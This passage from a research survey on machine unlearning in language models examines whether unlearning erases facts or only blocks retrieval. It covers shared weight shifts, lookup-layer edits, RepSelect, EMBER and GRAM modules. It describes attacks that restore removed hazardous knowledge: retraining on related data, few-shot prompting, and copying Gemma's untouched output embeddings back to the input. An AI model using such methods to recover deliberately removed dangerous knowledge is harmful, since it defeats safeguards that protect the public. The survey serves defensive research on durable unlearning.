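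The exception for RMU suggests that whether facts share a blocked pathway depends on the unlearning method. In a further comparison on WMDP, RMU worked better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was related to the test questions but did not necessarily contain the same facts. Gradient difference worked best when unlearning used the same question format as the test and the loss covered only the answer. Deeb and Roger suggest that forgetting may generalise more with RMU. If a block extends to facts missing from the unlearning text, that is good evidence that many facts share it.

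### Why facts trained together move together

Recovery shows that forgotten facts have something in common, but not how one update can affect them all. Palit and colleagues propose a mechanism for this in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns new facts and seems to forget old ones. They did not study unlearning, so applying their mechanism to it is an inference.

In their simplified memory, the question about fact i has the key

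kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is the same for all questions, eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. A weight matrix W turns each key into an internal state, hᵢ = Wkᵢ, and a later layer converts the state into an answer.

Let δᵢ be the error on new fact i, the gradient of its loss with respect to its internal state. Gradient training on n new facts then changes the weights at the rate

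dW/dt = −(1/n)(δ₁k₁ᵀ + δ₂k₂ᵀ + … + δₙkₙᵀ)

Substituting the formula for the keys splits this into a shared part and a specific part:

dW/dt = −√α δ̄μᵀ − (√(1 − α)/n)(δ₁e₁ᵀ + δ₂e₂ᵀ + … + δₙeₙᵀ)

where δ̄ is the average error. The shared part, −√α δ̄μᵀ, is a single term (a rank-one matrix) of the same form as the shared update in the toy memory, with the average error in place of b.

The shared part is much larger than the specific part if the errors point the same way. Suppose all the errors have length d and the vectors eᵢ are perpendicular to one another. The shared part then has size √α‖δ̄‖, and the specific part has size √(1 − α)d/√n. The simulation uses α = 0.5 and n = 128. With these values, the shared part is about 11 times as large (√128) if the errors are perfectly aligned. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average, and the two parts are about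 equal.

An old fact does not appear in the new training data, but its state hₐ = Wkₐ moves whenever W changes:

dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) × sum over new facts of (kᵢ · kₐ)δᵢ ≈ −α δ̄

The approximation holds because two different keys overlap by about α, almost entirely through μ. The result is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. The distances between them hardly change, and the information that distinguishes one fact from another survives. The later layer still gives wrong answers because the states have all moved towards the new answers.

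The errors align when the new answers share a feature that the model does not yet predict. In the simulation, all the new answers came from one half of the vocabulary, but the model initially spread its predictions over both halves, so every error pushed probability towards the same half. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, these pushes largely cancelled, and the model lost the old facts gradually instead of suddenly.

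### The collapse and return of old facts

A shared shift can also reverse during the same training. Because normalisation keeps each internal state at a standard size, a larger shift leaves less room for the information specific to each fact. Let s be the length of the shift and σ the length of the specific part of a state. Palit and colleagues find that the shift grows if

σγ(shared) − sγ(specific) > 0

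and shrinks if this quantity is negative. Each γ measures how strongly that part of the state favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions.

Early in training, the specific parts favour wrong answers, so γ(specific) is negative. Enlarging the shift reduces their influence and lowers the loss. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ(specific) becomes positive and the shift interferes with the specific parts. γ(shared) is then close to zero, because the shift no longer helps the model choose between answers in the right half of the vocabulary. Training therefore reduces the shift, and some old facts return even though the model is never trained on them again. In a version of the memory without normalisation, the collapse was permanent.

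Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-layer transformer that had learned invented biographies. They fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose employers, birthplaces and other details came from only half of the possible answers. Accuracy on old facts with answers in the other half fell to 53% after 30 steps, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. At the low point, subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores raised accuracy to 99%. When the new answers came from both halves, accuracy was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

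OLMo 2 1B showed the full pattern with only one of the two kinds of new facts. Its recall of old facts partly recovered in the run with invented people with random employers, cities and languages, but kept declining in the run with real products and their manufacturers.

The proposed explanation is that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, as a car model suggests a carmaker. A shared shift would therefore keep helping the model choose an answer, so training would not tend to reverse it. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate this cause.

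Removing the top direction of each weight update shows how much of the loss the shift might explain. The table's last column gives the share of the drop from the original 87% that this edit reversed.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts after training | Old facts after the edit | Share of loss reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 83% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 65% |
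| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | all |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 75% |

The removed direction made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. In the run with real products, removing it restored most of the lost facts, which continued training never did.

These percentages measure sharing imperfectly because the edit also removed some of the new learning. After 400 steps, the edit lowered accuracy on the new facts from 90% to 40% for invented people and from 100% to 66% for real products. But the comparison at equal accuracy on the new facts showed that the edit did more than undo the training.

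### Does the loss depend on the old fact or the new training?

If a shared shift hides old facts, forgetting should depend more on the new training than on how the model learned each old fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching Qwen3-4B one invented fact and then ten more, one at a time. They taught each fact with either one repeated statement or 24 varied examples, and repeated the experiment with 24 different first facts.

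The model remembered the first fact much more often when the ten later facts were taught through varied examples than through repeated statements, and the format of the first fact had no clear effect. After later training on repeated statements, the model correctly answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had learned that fact from repeated statements, and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. After later training on varied examples, the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%.

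This pattern fits a change that affects many old facts at once. It also fits a simpler explanation, that repeated statements teach the model to recite sentences and make it worse at answering questions. Either way, the model kept some of what it had learned. In a longer experiment with twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. Training had originally raised the log-probability of a statement of that fact, and a median of 69% of the increase remained.

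### Slow damage to individual facts

The common shift does not explain all forgetting. The approximation for old facts leaves out small overlaps between their specific keys and those of the new facts. These overlaps move different old states in different directions, and nothing in the training moves them back. The damage therefore accumulates as long as the new facts still produce errors.

This more local interference appears in the simulation's wrong answers. When the memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. Such a mistake suggests a change near one fact's own entry in the memory, which reversing a common shift cannot repair.

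Palit and colleagues also removed the shared direction from the update at every training step. This prevented the sudden collapse, but accuracy on the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, lower than the 51% without the intervention. In this memory, the shared shift caused the rapid loss of access, and changes specific to individual facts caused most of the lasting loss.

Slow loss can also have a less specific cause. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several ways. In one version, they fine-tuned a model on text that used only three of the six original expansions. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but it could still interpret them in a prompt and predict what came next. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more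 training.

The researchers varied the learning rate, η, to find out why. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if successive updates push it in the same direction, but only about η√t if the updates are random. The time needed to move a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent updates and 1/η² for random ones. Tripling the learning rate should make changes driven by consistent updates three times as fast and those driven by random updates nine times as fast.

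The rapid change in output followed the 1/η rule, and the slow loss of internal representations followed the 1/η² rule. Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated noise in the updates, not continued pressure against the deleted expansions, eventually destroyed the representations. A penalty that kept the weights near their original values delayed or prevented this loss without changing the initial suppression.

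They found a similar separation in a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped generating French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated later. When the researchers reintroduced French before that deterioration, the model recovered it immediately. After the deterioration, relearning was significantly worse.

These experiments show that a model can first suppress an ability and only much later lose the representations behind it. They provide less evidence about claim C, because the researchers did not test whether retraining on some grammar rules would restore others. They also suggest that whether information survives can depend on how long fine-tuning lasts, even with the same training objective.

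### Recovery after unrelated training

In the main comparison by Kodama and colleagues, logical clauses stood in for facts, and no two clauses used the same inputs. Retraining on other clauses could still restore a forgotten one, so recovery did not require the facts to overlap in content.

The effect was strongest for task-vector unlearning, which fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. Retraining on other clauses restored the target within 60 epochs in 83% of runs. Successful runs took a median of 14 epochs, compared with 10 when the network retrained on the target itself. After gradient ascent, recovery through other clauses was less common and took a median of 37 epochs.

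The researchers considered two explanations. Retraining might disturb a fragile block at random, or it might reverse the changes made by unlearning because the clauses share parts of the network. To compare these, they measured what fraction of each retraining change lay along the same line as the difference between the unlearned and original weights:

parallel fraction = ‖part of the change along that line‖ / ‖whole change‖

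The averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, whereas a random change to a clause with four inputs would average about 0.42. Kodama and colleagues therefore favour directed reversal over random drift as the explanation.

The measure has two weaknesses. It does not distinguish changes towards the original weights from changes away from them, although the clauses returned, which suggests that the weights moved back. The inputs to a clause are also interchangeable, so almost any training may change their weights by similar amounts and produce a high fraction. The clearer evidence for sharing is that unrelated training restored the target at all, but these networks are far simpler than language models.

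### A subspace shared across languages

A pathway could also be shared across languages, if a multilingual model uses the same weights for one fact in several languages. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested this with translated versions of TOFU in English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish. They used UNLEARN, which identifies and removes a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) of the weights associated with the target knowledge.

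The subspaces for different languages overlapped substantially. Removing the part they shared caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing the rest of one language's subspace mainly affected that language. This is stronger evidence of sharing than similar internal states would be, because it comes from removing the shared part and observing the effect.

Even so, after Llama 3 unlearned the facts in English, it failed TOFU's forgetting test in Hindi written in its own script, though it passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The difference between the two Hindi results agrees with Xiang and colleagues' finding that unlearning transfers better between languages with a common alphabet.

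The result supports a shared route to the same fact in different languages, but it does not show that different facts share a route. A subspace can contain separate directions for separate authors. Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, UNLEARN removes weights that it has linked to the knowledge. Lizzo and Heck report results only for this method and only for synthetic facts.

### Recovery through neighbouring facts

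Forgotten facts can return without a pathway that serves all facts of the same type. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, show this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, companies and other entities as vectors. One such model, TransE, also gives each relation a vector and treats a fact as plausible if

subject vector + relation vector ≈ object vector

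If a model has learned that Apple owns Beats Music, the vector for Beats Music plus the vector for "is owned by" should be close to the vector for Apple. An unlearning method can make the model forget this fact by moving the vectors for Beats Music and Apple. But other facts about Apple also depend on its vector, so they now fit less well. Further training on those facts moves Apple's vector back, and the forgotten fact becomes plausible again.

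Fazel and colleagues found that recovery came through these entity vectors, while the relation vectors, which every fact with the same relation uses, contributed little. The sharing was therefore mostly among facts about the same entity. A fact about Apple could help recover another fact about Apple, but not every fact about ownership.

Facts in a knowledge graph can help predict one another, so the researchers also gave the same additional training to a reference model that had never seen the forgotten facts. In one experiment, facts removed by an unlearning method called GraphDPO recovered well beyond the reference model's level. The excess was about as large as the original reduction from unlearning.

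This result makes recovery alone weaker evidence for a general retrieval pathway. However, it does not easily explain the recovery that Deeb and Roger observed, because facts such as the date of a coronation and the release of Pac-Man have no entities in common. It also does not transfer directly to transformers, because a fact's score in TransE depends on only three vectors, with no sequence of layers that could contain a broader pathway.

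### How much of an unlearning update is shared?

The common-shift mechanism suggests that whether many facts share a blocked pathway depends on the training objective. RMU gives every passage in the forget set the same target vector, so its errors should align well. DPO can have a similar effect if the preferred answer is always "I don't know". Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of a different answer for each question, so their errors should align only as much as the answers resemble one another. The random incorrect answer method trains the model on many different false answers, so its errors should align even less.

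The random birthdays fit this prediction, since they returned after RMU but mostly not after gradient difference or random incorrect answer. In K-FADE and CUT, a single shift hid many answers, which also suggests a shared pathway. The pre-trained facts fit less well, because their recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. A high rate was easier to reach for random incorrect answer, which had lowered accuracy less to begin with, but gradient difference had suppressed those facts. The alignment of the errors is therefore unlikely to be the only influence on recovery.

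A shared shift might also last longer in unlearning than in ordinary fine-tuning. Learning new facts eventually requires the model to give different answers to different questions, which can make training undo the shift. Unlearning doesn't require this if the model must respond to every forget question in the same way. However, the retain term discourages a very broad shift by penalising changes to the answers that the model should keep. The change is therefore likely to be shared within the forget set or its topic, rather than across every fact in the model.

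For pre-trained facts, the evidence favours substantial sharing of the blocked pathway, particularly when unlearning is brief and gives many questions the same target. It does not support a single block that accounts for all forgetting, because removing a common direction leaves some facts lost and longer training can damage facts individually. For invented facts learned by fine-tuning, gradient difference may remove much of the information itself.

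A stronger test would estimate a common direction from the facts in T, remove it from the unlearned model without retraining, and check whether the model recovers the facts in V. Recovery would show that the same change had blocked both groups. Retraining gives less clear evidence because it can weaken separate blocks together. Deeb and Roger separated the facts in this way but retrained the model, while Palit and colleagues removed directions but studied ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning.

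## Can unlearning be aimed at the stored facts themselves?

If unlearning fails because it disturbs retrieval and leaves the facts in place, it should last longer when training changes only the layers where the model looks facts up. Guo and colleagues found some support for this prediction, mainly with facts about athletes. Lee and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment and found no advantage in targeting the weights that had learned the facts. Both results can be true, because training can stop an answer without changing the weights that store the fact. Several methods from 2026 instead avoid directions that many texts share, edit weights that earlier methods ignored, or separate the knowledge while the model is being built.

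### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues compare two ways of choosing which weights to train. The usual way, which they call output tracing, picks the components that most affect the final answer when patched. They expected this to favour extraction, the later stage that turns a retrieved fact into an answer. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods they tried did score later MLP layers highest.

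Their alternative is to locate the earlier lookup stage. For the athletes, they used classifiers that predict a player's sport from the model's internal states, and found this stage in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

The answers in CounterFact, a dataset of many kinds of facts, are too varied for such classifiers, so the researchers used path patching instead. This method corrupts the signal along one route between two components and leaves the other routes alone. They first found the components that affect the answer directly and treated these as the extraction stage. They then found the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components and treated these as the lookup stage.

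### Edits to the lookup layers

Most of the experiments replace a fact instead of only suppressing it. The training loss rewards a false answer to the chosen questions, correct answers to other questions, and ordinary predictions on general text. Guo and colleagues also ran one plain unlearning task, in which the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives the accuracy for this task, where the multiple-choice questions offer four sports.

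| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |

With the original prompt, most of the methods look equally successful. When the format changes, however, the models from the two output-tracing methods, attribution patching and causal tracing, still choose basketball most of the time. The advantage of the lookup layers over training all the weights is much smaller. A model that had never learned the players' sports should score about 25% by guessing among the four sports, so a score of 11% suggests that the model avoids the answer "basketball".

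In another task, the researchers edited the model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a randomly chosen wrong sport. Only the lookup edits transferred well to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40% more often than with the other methods. On CounterFact, lookup edits also transferred best to multiple-choice questions, and they spread less to similar facts that should have stayed the same.

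For the relearning test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the rest. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Guo and colleagues describe a "stark difference" between localisation methods in the abstract of their 2025 conference paper. In the appendix to the earlier version, however, training all the weights, all the MLP layers or even randomly chosen weights gave results competitive with the lookup edits.

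The low recovery is also hard to interpret. Each athlete's true sport is one of only three, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% is an accuracy, the model did worse than guessing, probably because the false answers from the edit survived the retraining. Each athlete's false answer would then act as a separate block, and the true answer could still be stored without showing up in the test.

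On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% regardless of which weights the edit had changed, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the test was too weak there. This may be partly because they retrained on only 8 or 32 facts (half of 16 or 64), whereas Deeb and Roger used 628.

The internal evidence is better. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to identify an athlete's sport from the model's internal activations, using athletes they had not edited, then tested them on edited athletes. After causal-tracing edits, the classifiers could still detect the original sport in early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After lookup edits, they mostly detected the new sport, and from earlier layers onwards. The lookup edits therefore changed what the model retrieves, rather than only blocking an answer near the output. In Gemma-2-9B, though, training all the weights, all the MLP layers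 or random MLP layers did about as well as the lookup edits. These results don't establish erasure, because the old association may remain on a second path of the kind Hochman and colleagues found.

The researchers also argue that unrestricted training mainly changes extraction. They searched for about six million weights whose removal would suppress the chosen facts. When they searched the whole model, they removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.12% of those in the extraction MLP layers and 0.10% of those in the lookup layers, so the difference between extraction and lookup was almost entirely in the attention heads. When they searched only the MLP layers, they removed a slightly larger share of the lookup weights than of the extraction weights.

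### Facts confined to a known region

A localised method can fail because it targets the wrong weights or because the choice of weights matters little. Lee and colleagues first tested three existing localisation methods on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used each method to select 10% of the value vectors and trained only those with NPO. Choosing the 10% at random gave a better balance between forgetting and retention in both models.

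To remove any doubt about the right location, they then built models in which they knew where the facts were:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the authors in the retain set only. This was the reference model.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only these on the authors in the forget set. Whatever the model learned about those authors was now in this region.
3. They unlearned the authors in two separate runs. One run trained the region that held the facts, and the other trained a different random 10% of the value vectors.

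They repeated this with five random seeds for four unlearning methods: NPO, DPO, RMU and weighted gradient ascent, which concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Their main score summarises the trade-off between forgetting and retention over all of training, and higher is better. With NPO on Llama, the score was 0.619 for the region that held the facts and 0.625 for the other region. None of the 16 comparisons across methods, models and scores showed a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3).

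The researchers wondered whether the losses were too indirect for the right location to help, so they trained each region to make every MLP layer's output match the reference model's. The region that had never held the facts did this about as well as the region that had. They concluded that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed.

This conclusion concerns the model's behaviour. The run that trained the other region left the value vectors that had learned the facts unchanged. Deeb and Roger's definition requires the final weights to reveal nothing about the facts, so this run could not have removed them, however well it scored. Resetting the other region to its earlier values would restore the answers, and those values could not be the source of the answers because they come from a model that had never seen the forget set. The experiment therefore produced displacement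 by design, and the usual scores did not distinguish it from training the weights that held the facts.

### Where a fact is readable, causal or editable

The word "localisation" has three senses, and evidence for one does not establish the others:

- A fact is readable in a place if a classifier can recover it from the internal states there.
- A place is causal for the fact if intervening on it changes the answer.
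- A fact is editable in a place if changing the weights there changes the answer without much other damage.

Suppose early MLP layers add "Apple" to the vector for Beats Music. A classifier might detect the fact in any later layer that carries the vector forward, including layers that store nothing about the company. A late attention head that moves the information to the end of the prompt has a causal effect on the answer, but it may also move information about thousands of other facts. Editing weights in a third place may also change the answer, by cancelling "Apple" whenever Beats Music comes up.

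Guo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by finding where a fact was readable, for the athletes, and where it causally affected the output, for CounterFact. They then tested whether the edits held up under new prompt formats and retraining. Lee and colleagues showed that a fact can be edited in a region that had no part in learning it. The basketball results are consistent with this, since training any of several different sets of weights stopped the model from answering the original prompt. The choice of weights mattered more when the prompt format changed.

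The two studies also differ in the regions they compare. Guo and colleagues compare early lookup layers with later extraction layers, while Lee and colleagues drew both of their regions at random from the whole model, so each contained early and late value vectors. We therefore can't infer from Lee and colleagues' result whether early layers are a better target than late ones. Lee and colleagues also did not retrain the unlearned models, and the facts they studied were learned by training only a tenth of the model's value vectors. They acknowledge that facts learned by training all the weights might behave differently.

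The right weights to target may also change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The set of important attention components changed a great deal, and the set of important MLP components changed much less. They argue that localised unlearning and editing seem to work largely because these tasks depend on MLP layers, where the components identified before training remain roughly the right ones. Attention heads identified as storing facts could stop being the right targets sooner.

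### RepSelect: unlearning outside the shared directions

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) chooses directions within each MLP weight matrix instead of choosing layers. Each training token changes the matrix by the product of the matrix's input and the gradient at its output. Similar inputs make these changes add up along a few shared directions, as in the memory that Palit and colleagues simulated.

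Sondej and colleagues ranked these directions in Llama 3.1 8B by how much the inputs vary along them on hazardous biology text. The top directions corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while the lower ones corresponded to specialised content such as the name of a particular virus strain. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variance on harmless biology text.

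When an attacker fine-tuned the original model on the forget data, 34% of the measured change was in these 50 directions. The share was 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. The researchers conclude that ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same directions as the attacker's retraining. This is close to claim C, that the blocked part of the pathway is shared, except that the sharing involves directions in the weights.

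One of their measurements does not fit this account well. Variance on hazardous text was 3.6 to 4.3 times the variance on harmless text in the top directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times in the lowest ones. By that measure, the top directions are more specific to the forget set.

RepSelect shrinks the top directions before it updates the model. For an input a, it computes

a′ = a − sum over i of (1 − λ(min)/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ)vᵢ

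where v₁, v₂ and so on are the top 512 directions, λᵢ measures the strength of direction vᵢ, and λ(min) is the smallest of these strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its original component, and everything outside the 512 directions stays the same. RepSelect treats the output gradients in the same way. The method then makes a single update from one pass through the forget set.

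The researchers compared RepSelect with five other methods, including NPO, on three models and five datasets. Three of the datasets contained knowledge and two contained tendencies, such as flattering the user. Each method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. The researchers then retrained each model for ten epochs on related examples and recorded the highest probability of the unwanted answers in a separate test set.

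In all 15 combinations, RepSelect reduced that probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method did, with a median of 10. For hazardous biology in Llama, the probability was 0.017 after RepSelect and rose only to 0.033 under retraining.

In a separate test, the prompt included five hazardous questions with their answers as examples. The Llama model scored 0.001 after RepSelect and 0.511 after NPO, compared with 0.517 without unlearning. In the retraining experiment, NPO hardly lowered the probability of the biology answers within the permitted amount of damage, even before the attack. Its high score here therefore does not mean that the examples brought back knowledge it had removed. A good part of RepSelect's lead on knowledge may reflect how much forgetting it achieves with little damage, as well as how long the forgetting lasts.

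The results on abusive responses test durability better, because the other methods matched RepSelect there before the retraining attack. Retraining then fully reversed the other methods' effects. RepSelect kept some of its effect, but the probability of an abusive response from Llama rose from 0.128 to 0.178.

None of this shows that the facts were erased. In the toy example, RepSelect would make its changes along k₁, k₂ and k₃ and avoid μ. This could block each fact separately, so that retraining on fact 1 would leave the other facts blocked. The method is designed to overlap little with an attacker's update, so recovery should be low whether the other facts are erased or separately blocked.

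The same applies to a second attack, in which the attacker knew the method and limited the retraining to the low-variance directions. This raised the probability of the biology answers to only 0.023. But those directions would mostly be specific to the attacker's examples and might not match the ones that block the test facts. RepSelect's results are evidence of much stronger resistance to retraining and prompting, but they do not settle whether claim A is true.

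### EMBER: edits to the embedding matrix

Before the first layer, a language model looks up each token's starting vector in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector for "Hogwarts" can already carry information about Harry Potter, but most unlearning methods change only the MLP layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that the knowledge left in the embeddings helps a model relearn a concept after unlearning.

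Their method, EMBER, breaks the token vectors into features that small groups of tokens share. It picks out the features that belong mainly to words from texts about the target concept, and a language model checks the choice. For each affected token t, EMBER then subtracts those features:

new eₜ = eₜ − δ × sum over concept features i of yᵢₜzᵢ

where eₜ is the token's original vector, zᵢ is a feature's direction, and yᵢₜ is how much of that feature the token contains. With δ = 1, the edit subtracts exactly the estimated concept content. The researchers found that a larger δ often works better.

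The edits are small and fairly precise, affecting at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 0.14% of its vocabulary. A Gemma model given one such edit to remove Harry Potter, combined with changes to its MLP layers, could still talk about Prince Harry. When asked for the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts by adding it to three methods that change the MLP layers. The methods were RMU; CRISP, which fine-tunes the model to suppress features linked to the concept; and SNMF, which removes such features from the weights directly. The table gives Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 84%. Retraining used a few paragraphs about the concept.

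| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

The two RMU models had almost the same accuracy before retraining but differed by 23 percentage points afterwards, so they must have differed in some way that the first test did not detect. The direction of the edit also matters. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 84% to 46%, while adding random noise to the same token vectors lowered it only to 77%.

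These results support the idea that the embedding matrix helps a model recover forgotten knowledge, but they do not show whether the matrix stores the facts or only provides access to them. If the vector for "Hogwarts" no longer resembles the one the MLP layers were trained on, those layers may fail to retrieve facts they still store. One could test this by restoring the original vectors for the edited tokens while leaving the MLP changes in place. If the answers to many different questions returned, it would mean that the edit to the embeddings had mostly blocked access.

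A more direct reason to doubt that EMBER erases everything is that the removed embedding content is still in Gemma. Gemma normally uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens, but EMBER edits only the input copy, because changing the output copy badly damaged the text. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could copy the intact output matrix back to the input, which would undo the edit without retraining. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so it does not have this weakness. EMBER also edits only English tokens, so words in other languages may still lead to the same knowledge.

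### Entangled knowledge and collateral damage

Several of these methods assume that unlearning damages other knowledge because that knowledge shares parts of the model with the knowledge being removed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this assumption by building models with different amounts of sharing. They trained six 254-million-weight models on the same English Wikipedia text and treated biology as the knowledge to forget.

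To vary the sharing, they used selective gradient masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025). It reserves a few parts of the network for one subject. Here the subject is biology, and the reserved parts are one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Articles on biology update only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, training switches those parts off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

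Wybitul and colleagues trained several models, applying this procedure to between 0% and 100% of the training steps. As the proportion rose, biology became more separate from other subjects on three measures of the models' final internal states, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. They then unlearned biology in each model with three methods and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting.

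With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the damage was about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. The third method fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the damage was only about 1.3 times as large, and the results for different models overlapped. The model with 20% masking was an exception under RMU, where it did about as well as the most separated models.

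The text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the difference. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that the masking may have changed other properties of the models besides the entanglement. The experiment is good evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage, which earlier studies of damage to unrelated answers could only suggest. It doesn't show whether the knowledge survived, because it measures the loss on biology text, which would rise under either erasure or displacement.

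### GRAM: separate modules from the start

The same masking idea can make knowledge removable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that adds extra neurons to every layer of a transformer and divides them into modules, one for each category of knowledge with both useful and dangerous applications. According to Anthropic's account of the work, text on virology, for example, updates only the virology module. General text trains the model in the usual way. A developer can later delete a module, or keep it for users with a legitimate need.

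Training dangerous knowledge into a separate module differs from fine-tuning a finished model because the knowledge has a known location from the start. The facts in Lee and colleagues' experiment also had a known location, but unlearning could hide them by changing other weights. Deleting the module instead removes the weights that the dangerous text trained. Any knowledge that survives must be in the rest of the model, for example because some virology text lacked the right label and trained the general weights.

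Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with reference models, each trained without one category of data. They found evidence that one GRAM model can approximate several of these reference models, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. This comparison comes closer to showing erasure than the tests of RepSelect or EMBER, because the reference models did not learn from the dangerous data. A close match in performance still does not prove that the remaining weights contain nothing about the subject.

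AE Studio, the company where many of the researchers work, reports in its newsletter that the removal also held when researchers tried to fine-tune the knowledge back in. When they tried the same attack on a leading unlearning method, the knowledge returned almost to its original level. The newsletter is promotional, but the contrast agrees with the earlier relearning results. Anthropic calls the experiments preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. GRAM also requires developers to choose the categories before training, so it cannot remove a person's private details from an existing model.

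## What do tests of a model's answers miss?

Most evaluations of unlearning check only a model's answers. If a model used to name Apple as the owner of Beats Music and now names another company, the fact counts as forgotten. But a wrong answer to a direct question is consistent with both erasure and displacement. A model that has lost the fact can give the same answer as one that still stores it but fails at some step between processing the name and producing the output.

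The form of a wrong answer sometimes helps show what unlearning did to a model. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.2 3B forget four topics one after another. After unlearning with gradient difference, 84% of the model's replies to questions about those topics were gibberish. This suggests that unlearning disrupted the model, because a model that never learned a fact tends to guess fluently. A fluent refusal is less informative, because a model can learn to refuse whether or not it still stores the answer.

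### Other ways to ask for the same fact

An indirect question reaches a fact by a different route, so it may work even when the direct question is blocked. Each kind of question tests only part of the retrieval pathway.

| Kind of question | Example | What changes | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which company does Beats Music belong to? | The wording of the relation | Any route that does not start from the name "Beats Music" |
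| Reversed | Which music service does Apple own? | The model starts from Apple and has to name Beats Music | Lookup from "Beats Music" and output of "Apple" |
| Fact as a step | In which city is the owner of Beats Music based? | The model uses the fact without having to state it | Output of "Apple" |
| Subject not named | Who owns the streaming service launched by Dr. Dre's headphone company? | A description replaces the name | Lookup from the name itself |

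Which questions a block stops can suggest where it acts. A block triggered by the name "Beats Music" should stop the paraphrase and the question about the city, but may miss the question that only describes the service. A block on the word "Apple" near the output should stop the paraphrase and the description, but may miss the reversed question and the one about the city.

Some multi-step questions still involve the output stage. In *GONE* (2026), a benchmark that tests unlearning on knowledge graphs, the answer to the two- and three-step questions is the forgotten item itself. A model that writes out its reasoning may also have to state the intermediate fact.

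### Questions that omit the topic

Peleg and colleagues compared several of these routes for 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question might ask how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The reversed version asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and a third version refers only to a disaster in January 1986. The researchers wrote 15 variants of each question and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of them got the model to reveal it.

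They unlearned the facts once with only direct questions, and once with both direct and reversed questions and a more detailed retain set. The table shows the share of facts that Llama 3.2 3B still revealed.

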